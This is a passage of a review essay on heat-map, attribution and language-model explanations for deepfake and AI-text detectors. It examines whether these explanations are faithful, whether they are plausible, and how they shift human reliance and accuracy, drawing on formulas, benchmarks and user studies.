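# Artifact-based explanations and human trust in AI detectors

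## What are artifact-based explanations, and when is trust in a detector well placed?

A detector of synthetic media classifies images, videos, recordings or texts as either authentic or made or altered by AI. Suppose somebody uploads a photograph of a woman's face, and the detector labels it "fake" and lays a red patch over her left ear. The patch is an artifact-based explanation. It justifies the verdict by pointing to an artifact, a trace that the generator (the model that produced the picture) presumably left in its output. The viewer may see an earring that melts into the lobe, or an ear that looks like any other. Either way, the viewer has to decide whether to accept the verdict. The patch may help with that decision, or it may only make the verdict easier to accept.

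In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) showed participants face photographs under the sentence "AI predicts image to be: Synthetic (Fake)". Some participants also saw a coloured overlay on the face, with red marking the regions that weighed heavily in the detector's decision and blue marking those that weighed little. This overlay is called a heat map, or saliency map, and is the most common form of explanation for images.

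Three other forms matter here. For text, the usual explanation shades words in the suspect essay, darker where a word did more to push the verdict towards "human" or "machine". The scores behind the shading are called token attributions. A related form is the if-then rule. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) gives the example of a rule by which the word "delve" in a document leads the detector to answer "machine" in 70% of cases. The third form is the exaggerated artifact, where the system redraws the picture or video with the suspicious distortion enlarged, so that a faint warp along a jaw becomes an obvious wobble.

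Written reasons are the newest form of explanation. A multimodal language model, which can take images, video or audio as input as well as text, writes a sentence or a paragraph about why the item is fake, such as that the lips lag behind the speech or the light on the face comes from the wrong side. Developers now adapt the wording to the reader. *XPlainVerse*, a benchmark of one million real and manipulated images, supplies technical explanations for analysts and simplified ones for everyone else.

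Companies that sell detectors present these explanations as a way to win trust. *Visual Deepfake Detection Explainability*, by El-Gaaly, Meyerson and Bharaj on the website of the detector company Reality Defender, says that customers "need more than just a real or fake decision to build trust". A competitor, Resemble AI, says in *explainable ai in deepfake detection techniques* that explanations help people "build confidence in automated decisions". Both vendors are making claims about their own products, and neither supports them with a test on users. The Reality Defender page does acknowledge a limit, however. It shows a face swap with red over the left temple, where the blending left a visible blur, and a fully generated face with red over the eyes and nose, where the company believes its detector picked up frequency patterns that no viewer could see. El-Gaaly and colleagues concede that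 a heat map may highlight regions that look ordinary to a person, and that people "search for explanations within the explanations". So the woman's ear may be red for a reason unrelated to how ears look. Whether such a map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the detector used, is a separate question from whether it looks convincing.

Academic reviewers share the vendors' hope and have better reasons for it. *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* (2025), a survey of explainable deepfake forensics, describes a "trust gap" between the accuracy of detectors and the credibility that courts, newsrooms and moderators require. The survey is right that courts want to know which region was manipulated, which a probability alone doesn't show. But closing the gap isn't always good. If a detector is less reliable than people believe, a persuasive explanation increases trust that is already too high.

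### Five measures that studies run together

"The explanation helped" can mean at least five things, and a study that measures one of them often reports it as another.

Accuracy is the share of a person's final answers that are correct. Confidence is how sure the person feels about those answers, and it is a poor stand-in for accuracy even when no detector is involved. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged audiovisual deepfakes from two datasets. Their self-rated confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points on one dataset and 13 on the other. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants classified 79% of real videos correctly but 72% of deepfakes, while their average confidence was nearly the same for both (3.57 and 3.56).

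An explanation can therefore raise confidence without improving accuracy. In a survey of 15 people for *LayLens* (2025), a tool that rewrites technical explanations of deepfakes in plain language, 80% felt more confident about spotting deepfakes in future. But all ten images each participant saw were manipulated, so no one had a chance to reject a false alarm.

Stated trust is a person's belief that the detector is reliable, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is how often the person's final answer follows the detector's verdict. The two can easily differ. A moderator with four hundred posts in the queue may follow a detector she thinks is mediocre because she has no time to do anything else. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived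 risk or self-confidence also plays a role. Boyd and colleagues nonetheless treat the rate of agreement between their participants and the detector as a sign of trust, as do many other researchers.

Agreement is a loose measure even of reliance. If a viewer already thought the photograph was fake, her agreement with the detector doesn't show whether it influenced her. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts reliance only where the person's first answer differed from the AI's advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it conflicts with their own. To apply either definition directly, a researcher has to record one answer before the verdict appears and another after it. But as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, people may anchor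 on their first guess, and few users of a detector write down a guess beforehand outside the laboratory.

The last of the five is the ability to predict the detector. Schoenegger and colleagues tested it in four steps. Participants looked at a detector's decisions on one set of documents, guessed its decisions on a second set, received explanations for the first set, and then guessed again on the second. The instructions told them to predict the detector's decisions, not to work out who had written the text. Someone who has noticed that a detector reacts to "delve" could do very well at this and still be bad at recognising machine-written prose. The skill is still useful because a person who can predict what a detector will do with an unusual text may also see where it is likely to go wrong.

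*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice in general. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight the rate of agreement with the AI, and eight the participants' confidence. Thirteen measured how often people accepted wrong advice, but only eight measured how often they rejected right advice. The sample favoured studies that measure appropriate reliance, because Raees and Papangelis had excluded those whose only behavioural measures were accuracy, agreement or changes of mind. They reasoned that none of these shows whether people followed the AI when they should have.

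### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibrated trust

Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as following the detector when it is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. These definitions apply case by case, and they are the most useful ones for somebody looking at a single photograph.

Other researchers use the same words for how much people rely on the AI overall, which can lead to opposite diagnoses of the same people. For Schoeffer and colleagues, people over-rely when the share of recommendations they accept exceeds the AI's accuracy, and under-rely when it falls short. Guo and colleagues compare how often people follow the AI with how often an ideally rational decision-maker would, given the same information. They developed this standard because two kinds of findings seem to conflict. Many experiments find that a person with AI advice does better than the person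 alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests people should have followed the AI more. Yet researchers who sort the same errors case by case often trace most of the loss to wrong advice that people accepted. Both can be right, because people may accept too little advice overall and also accept the wrong pieces of it.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the detector's real accuracy, across cases and over time. It can be low, as when a person doubts a detector that is right half the time. How readily to act on a verdict also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats the checking of AI output as a signal-detection task, like a radar operator deciding which blips are aircraft. It describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. A teacher about to accuse a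 student should need stronger evidence before acting on a detector's verdict than a picture editor who can choose another picture.

### What more agreement does to accuracy

A small model shows why accuracy is such a treacherous measure here. Take a task with two possible answers, real and fake. Let *p* be the detector's accuracy, *r* the rate at which people agree with it when it is right, and *w* the rate at which they agree when it is wrong. A person ends up correct either by agreeing with a right verdict or by rejecting a wrong one, because with two answers whoever rejects a wrong verdict lands on the truth. So

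final accuracy = *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*).

In these terms *w* is the rate of over-reliance and 1 − *r* the rate of under-reliance.

Suppose an explanation makes people more likely to agree with the detector whether it is right or wrong, so that their rates of agreement with right verdicts (*r*) and wrong verdicts (*w*) both rise by *d*. If the detector is right a proportion *p* of the time, people gain *p*·*d* in accuracy from accepting more right verdicts and lose (1 − *p*)·*d* from catching fewer wrong ones. The net change is *d*(2*p* − 1), so their accuracy improves whenever the detector is right more than half the time, even though they have learned nothing about which verdicts to doubt.

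Suppose that, without an explanation, people agree with 70% of a detector's right verdicts and 50% of its wrong ones. One explanation might raise both rates by ten points. Another might help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, raising agreement with right verdicts to 75% and lowering agreement with wrong ones to 45%.

| Detector accuracy *p* | No explanation (*r* = 0.70, *w* = 0.50) | More agreement (*r* = 0.80, *w* = 0.60) | Better discrimination (*r* = 0.75, *w* = 0.45) |
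|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

With a detector that is right 90% of the time, extra agreement raises accuracy from 0.68 to 0.76. With *p* at 0.5 it has no effect, and with *p* at 0.4 it lowers accuracy from 0.58 to 0.56. Better discrimination adds 0.05 in every row. In the top row, an experimenter who compared the two explanations on accuracy alone would prefer the one that only made people more compliant.

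There is a case for that preference. If a detector is right 90% of the time and will stay that accurate, a person who accepts all its verdicts will score 0.90, which is higher than every figure in that row. In the no-explanation column, people lose 27 points of accuracy by rejecting correct verdicts and only 5 by accepting wrong ones, so under-reliance reduces accuracy more than over-reliance does, even though people miss half of the detector's errors. But if people should simply accept every verdict, a plain statement of the detector's accuracy might work as well as an explanation, and the person adds nothing as a check on the detector.

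The formula can also be rearranged so that the two effects stand apart. Write *m* for the midpoint between *r* and *w*, and *g* for the gap *r* − *w*. Then

final accuracy = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)·*m* + *g*/2.

The middle term is the accuracy people gain or lose by agreeing with the detector more often, and its size and sign depend on the detector. The last term is the accuracy they gain by telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and it is the same whatever the detector's accuracy. If the gap is zero, the formula reduces to the straight line that Schoeffer and colleagues derived for people who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect. Such people become more accurate the more they agree with the AI, as long as it is better than chance, but never more accurate than the AI itself.

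An accuracy gain alone therefore does not show that people's judgment has improved, and it can even hide a decline. If *p* stays at 0.9 while an explanation raises *r* from 0.70 to 0.72 and *w* from 0.50 to 0.65, accuracy rises from 0.680 to 0.683 even though people have become much worse at catching the detector's mistakes. Better judgment requires a wider gap between *r* and *w*, which readers can check only if the study reports agreement separately for right and wrong verdicts.

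### Why *p* does not stay put

A detector can do worse than a coin toss, with an accuracy of 0.4 for example, because *p* depends on the items being judged as well as on the detector. Schoeffer and colleagues leave such cases out of their analysis. According to *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), detectors lose accuracy on manipulation methods that were not in their training data and on files that were processed afterwards, and benchmark datasets can contain unrealistic artifacts that inflate the published scores. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) covers 20 generators and finds detectors that were competent on some, such as the face-swapping tools SimSwap and BlendFace, but could not tell real from fake on others, such as the image generator PixArt and the lip-syncing tool Wav2Lip. If a new generator's pictures mostly pass as real, *p* is below one half for those pictures.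 A user who learned to trust the detector on last year's fakes has then moved to a lower row of the table without being warned.

Prevalence, the share of fakes among the items, can have the same effect on a single kind of verdict. In another invented example, a detector examines 1,000 photographs, of which 40 are fake. It catches 30 of the fakes but also flags 48 of the 960 genuine photographs. It is right about 942 photographs overall, but only 30 of its 78 "fake" verdicts, or 38%, are correct. The 38% is what matters for the woman with the red ear, and an explanation that made viewers more willing to accept "fake" verdicts would make them less accurate about the flagged photographs.

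### Reading the gap

Even a person who ignores the detector completely can have a gap. If she is right 60% of the time on her own, she will agree with 60% of the detector's right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. A gap of 0.20 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone checked anything. The important measure is how much the gap changes when the explanation is added, with the same kind of people, the same items and the same verdicts.

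Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, remove this background agreement by looking only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. They call the rate of following correct advice the hit rate and the rate of following incorrect advice the false-alarm rate. From these they compute *d*′, the ability to tell good advice from bad, and a separate response bias, the general readiness to take advice of any quality. Guo and colleagues similarly separate the payoff people lose by relying too much or too little from the payoff they lose by relying on the AI at the wrong times. These measures do not always match the plain gap between the two rates. In the invented example above, moving from 0.70 and 0.50 to 0.80 and 0.60 leaves the gap at 0.20 but raises *d*′ slightly, from 0.52 to 0.59. The plain gap has the advantage that readers can work it out by subtracting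 one percentage from the other.

Berger and colleagues applied their measures to ten datasets, one of them on deepfake videos, with more than 41,000 human judgments in total. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and 20% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. If the viewer who is right 60% of the time alone switched at those rates, her agreement with right verdicts would rise from 0.60 to about 0.74, and her agreement with wrong verdicts from 0.40 to 0.52. The gap between the two would grow only from 0.20 to just under 0.22. On these assumptions, plain advice mostly made people agree more. Four of the ten datasets, on beer reviews, book reviews, hotel reviews and skin lesions, also had conditions with explanations, and there Berger and colleagues found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

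## Do the explanations show what the detector actually used?

An explanation can help someone reject a wrong verdict by exposing bad grounds for it. Suppose a detector flags a genuine news photograph as AI-generated, and the heat map highlights the agency's logo in the corner. The viewer has good reason to doubt the verdict if the highlighted area actually drove the detector's score. Whether it did depends partly on how the software produced the explanation, and the common methods differ considerably.

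### Class activation maps

Many heat maps are based on the class activation map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) derived it for convolutional networks in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. These networks are image classifiers built from layers of small pattern-matching units. Each unit in the last of these layers responds to some visual pattern, and its activation is a number for how strongly it responds at each cell of a coarse grid over the picture. The grids in their experiments were about 14 by 14 cells.

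Write *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) for the activation of unit *k* at cell (*x*, *y*), and *F*ₖ for the sum of that unit's activations over the whole grid. The network multiplies each *F*ₖ by a weight *w*ₖ that it learned in training. Adding up the results gives the score for the class "fake":

*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *F*ₖ.

The order of addition makes no difference, so one can add across the units first and keep the cells apart:

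*M*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*).

*M* is the class activation map. Its values add up to *S*, so each value is one cell's contribution to the score. The software stretches the map to the size of the photograph and colours the high values red.

In an invented example, a detector has two units and a grid of four cells. One unit responds to smeared edges and has a weight of 2, and the other responds to fine skin texture and has a weight of −1. Over the ear, their activations are 3 and 1, which gives 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The cheek (0 and 2) gives −2, the hair (1 and 0) gives 2 and the background (0 and 1) gives −1. The ear has the highest value, so it turns red. The four values add up to 4, which is exactly the score the network computes.

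The viewer sees the 5 but not the smeared edges that produced it, because the sum doesn't show how much each unit contributed. A class activation map therefore shows where the score came from, but not why. It also requires a network that ends in this simple way, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from existing networks, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. Grad-CAM, a later variant used in many deepfake studies, doesn't require removing layers because it calculates the weights from gradients, which measure how much the score would change if an activation changed slightly. In networks that don't end in this simple way, however, its values need not add up to the score.

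### LIME and SHAP

LIME needs no access to the detector's inner layers. It alters the input, runs the detector again and records how the score moves. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure. The software cuts the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes many copies, greying out a random selection of patches in each. The detector scores every copy. LIME then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from the list of visible patches, choosing the coefficients that minimise

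Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

Here *z* is an altered copy and *z*′ is the list of patches still visible in it. The detector's score is *f*(*z*), the formula's prediction is *g*(*z*′), and π(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient in the formula becomes its weight in the explanation. The same steps apply to text, with words in place of patches.

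Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw that a text classifier's test accuracy did not reveal. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" happened to be in the atheism group.

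"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes a case the method cannot handle. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", showing which patches of a photograph mattered cannot explain the label, because the tone is everywhere. Some image generators likewise leave traces across the whole picture.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory to divide a model's score among the input features. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the features as players and the prediction as the payout they divide. Suppose a detector scores a face 0.2 with the ear and mouth both hidden, 0.5 with only the ear visible, 0.4 with only the mouth visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the ear first adds 0.3 and revealing it second adds 0.5,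 so the ear's share is the average, 0.4. Revealing the mouth first adds 0.2 and revealing it second adds 0.4, so the mouth's share is 0.3. The two shares add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

With 50 patches there are more than a quadrillion combinations to try, so SHAP estimates the shares from a sample. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) says that SHAP's general-purpose approximations assume that the features are independent and the model is linear. Neighbouring patches of a face are not independent, so the shares are never as neat in practice as they are in the example.

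### How a language model comes to its reasons

*EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of producing written explanations. A single multimodal model may write both the verdict and the reasons, or a separate detector may supply cues, such as a heat map or a score, which a language model turns into prose. Developers usually train the model that writes the explanation on reference explanations, which teaches it how forensic experts phrase things. Neither design checks whether the cues mentioned in the explanation influenced the verdict.

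*Explaining Without Forgetting* (2026) attaches a language model to existing deepfake detectors and measures how closely it follows them. With three of the detectors, on video datasets that were new to them, the combined system repeated 82% to 98% of the detector's wrong verdicts. Its explanations therefore do not give readers an independent check on the detector. The paper cautions that these figures cover only the verdicts and do not show that the explanations reflect the evidence the detector used.

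Even when the same model detects fakes and explains its verdicts, the explanations may not show what the verdicts were based on. *Omni-Fake* (2026) trained a detector with rewards for good explanations, then removed those rewards. The explanations became much less similar to the reference texts, but detection hardly changed. If the model had based its verdicts on its stated reasons, detection would probably have worsened too.

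A language model writes from left to right, so reasons it gives after the word "fake" can't have influenced that word. Putting the reasons first may help. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) found signs that training a model to reason before answering changes how it decides, but does not establish exactly how.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

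*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. In the paper's example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations produces a justification after the model has made its decision. Such justifications tend to be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was correct. If a system writes equally convincing reasons for its right and wrong verdicts, people will agree more with both.

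Faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation useful. A faithful map of a frequency pattern may look like random blotches, as with the fully generated face on Reality Defender's page. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it happens to point at a real flaw that the viewer can check for herself, such as a melted earring. Evaluating an explanation therefore means checking whether it reflects what the detector used and whether what it describes is in the picture, as well as whether it convinces people.

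### Testing faithfulness by removing and keeping

Researchers can't read a network's reasons directly, so they change the input and measure how the detector's score changes. If the highlighted parts drove the verdict, removing them should lower the score a great deal, and keeping only those parts should leave it nearly unchanged. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, made these tests standard under the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both measure the fall in score, so a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. *ERASER* scores agreement with human highlights separately.

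The tests are easier to pass than they look. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to raise the scores without changing the classifier's predictions on ordinary inputs. On one dataset, it raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65. This is possible because the tests remove words, which makes the text look different from normal text, so a system can behave differently in the test than in use.

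Images with missing pixels raise a similar problem even when nobody is cheating. A face with a grey hole is unlike anything in the detector's training data, and earlier work had found that blanking out regions can even make a deepfake detector more accurate. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, therefore kept the regions and searched for faint noise that, when added to them, would make the detector classify the face as real. They divided each face into about 50 segments and added noise to the one, two or three that an explanation method ranked highest. The more the detector's accuracy fell, the better the method had identified the regions the detector relied on.

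For one type of face swap, adding noise to LIME's top three segments cut the detector's accuracy from 97.8% to 24.5%, while using the top three from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, cut it only to 57.1%. LIME performed best overall, but it had an advantage because it assigned weights to the same segments that the test altered, while the other methods' maps had to be averaged over them. When Tsigos and colleagues ran an older test that takes its regions from the genuine version of each image, another method, SOBOL, performed best.

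Another approach, used in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), is to replace a network's learned weights with random ones and compare the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that methods that had seemed to differ could both pass on specially designed tasks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rely on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. When a paper's abstract calls a method "faithful", it usually means that the method did well on one of these tests.

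### A detector without the invisible cues

Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, changed the detector instead of the explanation. Networks readily pick up high-frequency patterns, which are very fine variations in brightness from pixel to pixel that people can barely see. Wang and colleagues smoothed these patterns away with a filter that preserves edges, and trained the detector on the smoothed images. Without them, the detector has to use other cues, and a map of those cues might make sense to a person.

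They first tested this on images with known artifacts. They added faint stripes and a small white square to 10,000 face photographs and trained a network to tell these from 10,000 untouched ones. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the large striped areas and did not highlight the square. After filtering, the maps highlighted the square, and accuracy fell from 100% to 99.8%.

Wang and colleagues then compared the detectors on real photographs and faces from StyleGAN, an image generator. The ordinary detector classified 99.97% correctly and the filtered one 98.57%, or 3 errors per 10,000 images compared with 143. When they gave the ordinary detector filtered images, its accuracy dropped to 50%, which is chance, so it had depended almost entirely on patterns that no viewer could see.

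In the removal test, removing the 20% of pixels that this detector's heat map ranked highest left its accuracy at around 99%, while removing a random 20% reduced it to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute this odd result to the cue being a fine pattern across the whole image, which random holes disrupt but a few solid holes leave mostly intact. They conclude that pixel removal is the wrong test for a global cue. Whether or not they are right, a viewer who thought the red regions showed where the evidence of fakery was would have been misled. For the filtered detector the result was as expected, with accuracy near chance after removal of the top 20% of pixels and around 75% after random removal.

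Wang and colleagues also showed 84 people 20 fake faces each. Every face came with two heat maps, one from each detector, and the question "Which explanation heatmap is closer to your idea that the image is fake?" Of the 84 participants, 69 (82.1%) chose the filtered detector's map for most of the faces, and that detector's maps received 71.0% of all votes.

Such a vote can show which map is more plausible, meaning that it better fits people's own ideas. Plausibility has some value, since a map that confuses people doesn't help them. But all the images were fake, and participants knew this from the question. They never had to decide whether to believe a verdict, and they never saw a convincing map for a real image wrongly flagged as fake. They would presumably also have liked maps made by hand, with red patches painted over odd earrings and crooked teeth. The reason to think the filtered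 maps are also more faithful comes from the removal test, not the vote.

Afterwards, 73.2% of participants felt they had become better at recognising fakes, and 91.5% thought the heat maps had helped. Wang and colleagues treat these responses as encouraging, but they did not test whether anyone had improved.

### Sixteen methods and a hundred people

A vote between two maps also limits people to what the software offers. In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) instead asked 100 people to make their own explanations. Participants looked at fake images from a set of 52, clicked on one or two points where they thought they saw traces of AI, and wrote down why. The researchers drew a circle around each click and combined the circles into a "human mask" for each image. They then compared the masks with the maps that 16 explanation methods produced for four detectors, using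 cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no overlap.

The best-matching method depended on the detector and the kind of image, and matches were better for pictures without people. When a picture contained a person, participants focused on the face and hands, while the detectors often responded to something else. Matches were poor for DALL-E 2, an older generator whose flaws are comparatively easy to see. The detectors apparently did not rely on the flaws that people noticed in its images.

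The gap widened when Poletti and colleagues sorted the written reasons into twelve kinds and made a separate mask for each. Even the best combination of method and detector reached a similarity of only 0.38 for clicks about texture and detail, 0.29 for perspective and lighting, and 0.22 for nonsensical writing. The researchers suggest that detectors respond to blends of low-level features rather than to single ideas such as "the shadow falls the wrong way". If so, a language model that cites the shadow because this appeals to readers is probably not describing what the detector used.

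All of this measures plausibility, as Poletti and colleagues say. They assume that the papers introducing the 16 methods already established their faithfulness, but their own results make that hard to accept. The class activation methods mostly agreed with one another when applied to the same detector and images, but SHAP and a method that slides a blank square over the picture produced clearly different maps. These maps cannot all be complete accounts of the same decision. Matching a viewer's clicks is also an odd goal, because a map that did so perfectly would show her only what she had already noticed, and might just make her surer of it.

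### TriDF: are the flaws in the picture?

Written explanations can make false claims about the picture. *Beyond Generation* (2026) reviews studies in which multimodal models described distortions that were not there. In *TriDF*, Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to count such invented details. It has about 5,000 pairs of real and fake images, videos and audio clips, covering 16 kinds of deepfake. Human annotators recorded which artifacts each fake contains, using a fixed list that ranges from blur and flicker to impossible anatomy and unreadable text.

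Models answer true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about these artifacts and also write open answers. In one kind of open question the model learns that the item is fake and has to list the flaws. In the other it has to give a verdict first and then its reasons. A separate language model converts each answer into a list of named artifacts, and three scores follow:

- *Cover* is the share of the annotated artifacts that the answer mentions.
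- *CHAIR* is the share of the artifacts in the answer that the annotators did not record.
- *Hal* is the share of answers that contain at least one such unsupported artifact.

Suppose annotators found five artifacts in a fake portrait and a model names four, two of which are on the annotators' list. Cover is 2/5, or 0.4, and CHAIR is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The answer also counts towards Hal. An answer that names no artifact gets a CHAIR of 1, and so does any answer that calls a fake real, so CHAIR partly penalizes wrong verdicts.

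Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model on images, gave the right verdict 73% of the time, but 93% of its answers contained an unsupported artifact and its CHAIR was 0.56. On video, its accuracy fell to 60% and its CHAIR rose to 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the most genuine artifacts when told that an image was fake (a Cover of 0.64), but its answers were about twice as long as other models' and its CHAIR was 0.62. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

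Jiang-Lin and colleagues also found models that correctly listed a fake's flaws when told it was fake, but called the same kind of item real when they had to decide for themselves. Knowing the answer helped the models find reasons, whereas an explanation is supposed to report the reasons that led to the answer. The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) reports a compatible conclusion from a competition, that strong detectors do not necessarily give explanations that cite the right visual evidence.

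TriDF can't show whether an artifact influenced the verdict. A model might correctly identify a blurred jawline but base its verdict on something else. The benchmark also depends on what annotators could perceive, which seriously limits its use on fakes with no visible flaws.

### EviDet: did the detector use them?

Zhang and colleagues built EviDet to address this gap. They call an observable trace of manipulation an *artifact*, and reserve *evidence* for an artifact that demonstrably supports the detector's prediction. For example, a warped ear is an artifact, but it counts as evidence only if removing the ear lowers the detector's score.

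EviDet divides an image into 32 by 32 patches and gives each a score between 0 and 1. These scores form an evidence map, which weights the features used for the verdict. During training, the system processes each correctly flagged fake twice more, once keeping mainly the high-scoring patches and once suppressing them. Training rewards the detector when the "fake" verdict holds after the first change and weakens after the second.

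On test images, keeping only the selected patches lowered the detector's probability of "fake" by 0.065, and removing them lowered it by 0.788. For Grad-CAM the figures were 0.263 and 0.176, so its map was poor at finding what this detector used. Both halves of the test are needed, because keeping only random patches lowered the probability by just 0.062, about as little as keeping EviDet's selection, while removing them lowered it by only 0.054. The comparison favours EviDet, since Zhang and colleagues had trained the detector to depend on the patches that its map selects. Grad-CAM might do better on a detector without that training. But making a detector depend on its own explanation is a sensible aim, and over 92% of the fakes it flagged passed both halves individually.

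To turn the evidence map into sentences, a language model calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the map and once with a blank one. It then favours words that the map makes more likely. A stock phrase such as "inconsistent lighting" would be about as likely with a blank map, so this method makes it less likely to be chosen.

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations on TriDF's images. Turning on this comparison lowered CHAIR from 0.73 to 0.54. Both versions used the same verdicts, so the improvement came entirely from the text of the explanations.

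| System, on TriDF images | Accuracy | Cover | CHAIR | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EviDet without the comparison | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| EviDet | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

A CHAIR of 0.54 means that, on average, more than half of the artifacts named in an answer were not on the annotators' list, counting each missed fake as a complete failure. 84% of answers still contained at least one unsupported artifact. EviDet beat the models Zhang and colleagues compared it with, but those were all openly available models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no evidence map, has nearly the same CHAIR in Jiang-Lin and colleagues' results.

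The score also leaves the question of faithfulness partly open. CHAIR compares the sentences with the annotators' list, not with the detector. The keep-and-drop test does examine the detector, but it tests the evidence map, not the sentences. The map only makes matching sentences more likely, so the two can disagree. In one failure that Zhang and colleagues publish, the map was strongest on an edited stop sign, but the text described the post and two pedestrians as edited too. In another, EviDet mistook a synthetic picture of a tent for a real photograph, and the explanation cited the consistent sunlight and natural shadows, which would only have reassured a reader who had doubts.

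### Models that judge explanations

Human annotation is slow, so developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's explanations. *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (2026) develops such a judge for deepfake reasoning, though Zhang and colleagues object that the judge mainly measures plausibility. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such judges perform. Its benchmark, XAIGID-RewardBench, has about 3,000 items, each with an image and two explanations of why it is real or fake. Human annotators marked the better explanation, or chose "tie" or "both bad".

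The best judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the annotators' winner 88.76% of the time. Yang and colleagues compare this with 98.3% agreement between two humans and conclude that the models lag behind. The human figure comes from a trial with 100 items and counts only those on which both annotators chose a winner. With all four answers allowed, the two humans agreed on 68.0% of items, and the best model matched the annotations on 68.9% of the benchmark. That measure shows no visible gap between the best model and humans, mainly because people often disagree about whether an explanation is good.

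It is also unclear what a judge learns by imitating these annotators. They were told to look past the one-word verdict and, under the rubric, to judge whether an explanation formed a proper argument, regardless of whether it was right. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the seven models at detection and caught 90% of the fakes, but its explanations won only 33% of their comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 58% of the fakes, and its explanations won 94% of their comparisons. Yang and colleagues also included explanations written by people in the rankings. These placed below those from both Gemini models, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the human answers being shorter and less detailed.

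## Do heat maps help people judge faces and images?

To test whether a heat map helps, researchers have to ask people to judge whether pictures are real or fake, showing some people only the detector's verdict and others both the verdict and the map. Few have done this. The largest such experiment, which Boyd and colleagues ran at the University of Notre Dame, had 1,560 participants.

For the main part they recruited 1,260 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person judged 18 faces without help and then 18 new faces with one kind of help: the verdict in a sentence, a heat map with no verdict, or both. Each set contained six real photographs and twelve synthetic faces, two from each of six generators. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each face and mark the regions that led to their answer, and they were never told whether they were right.

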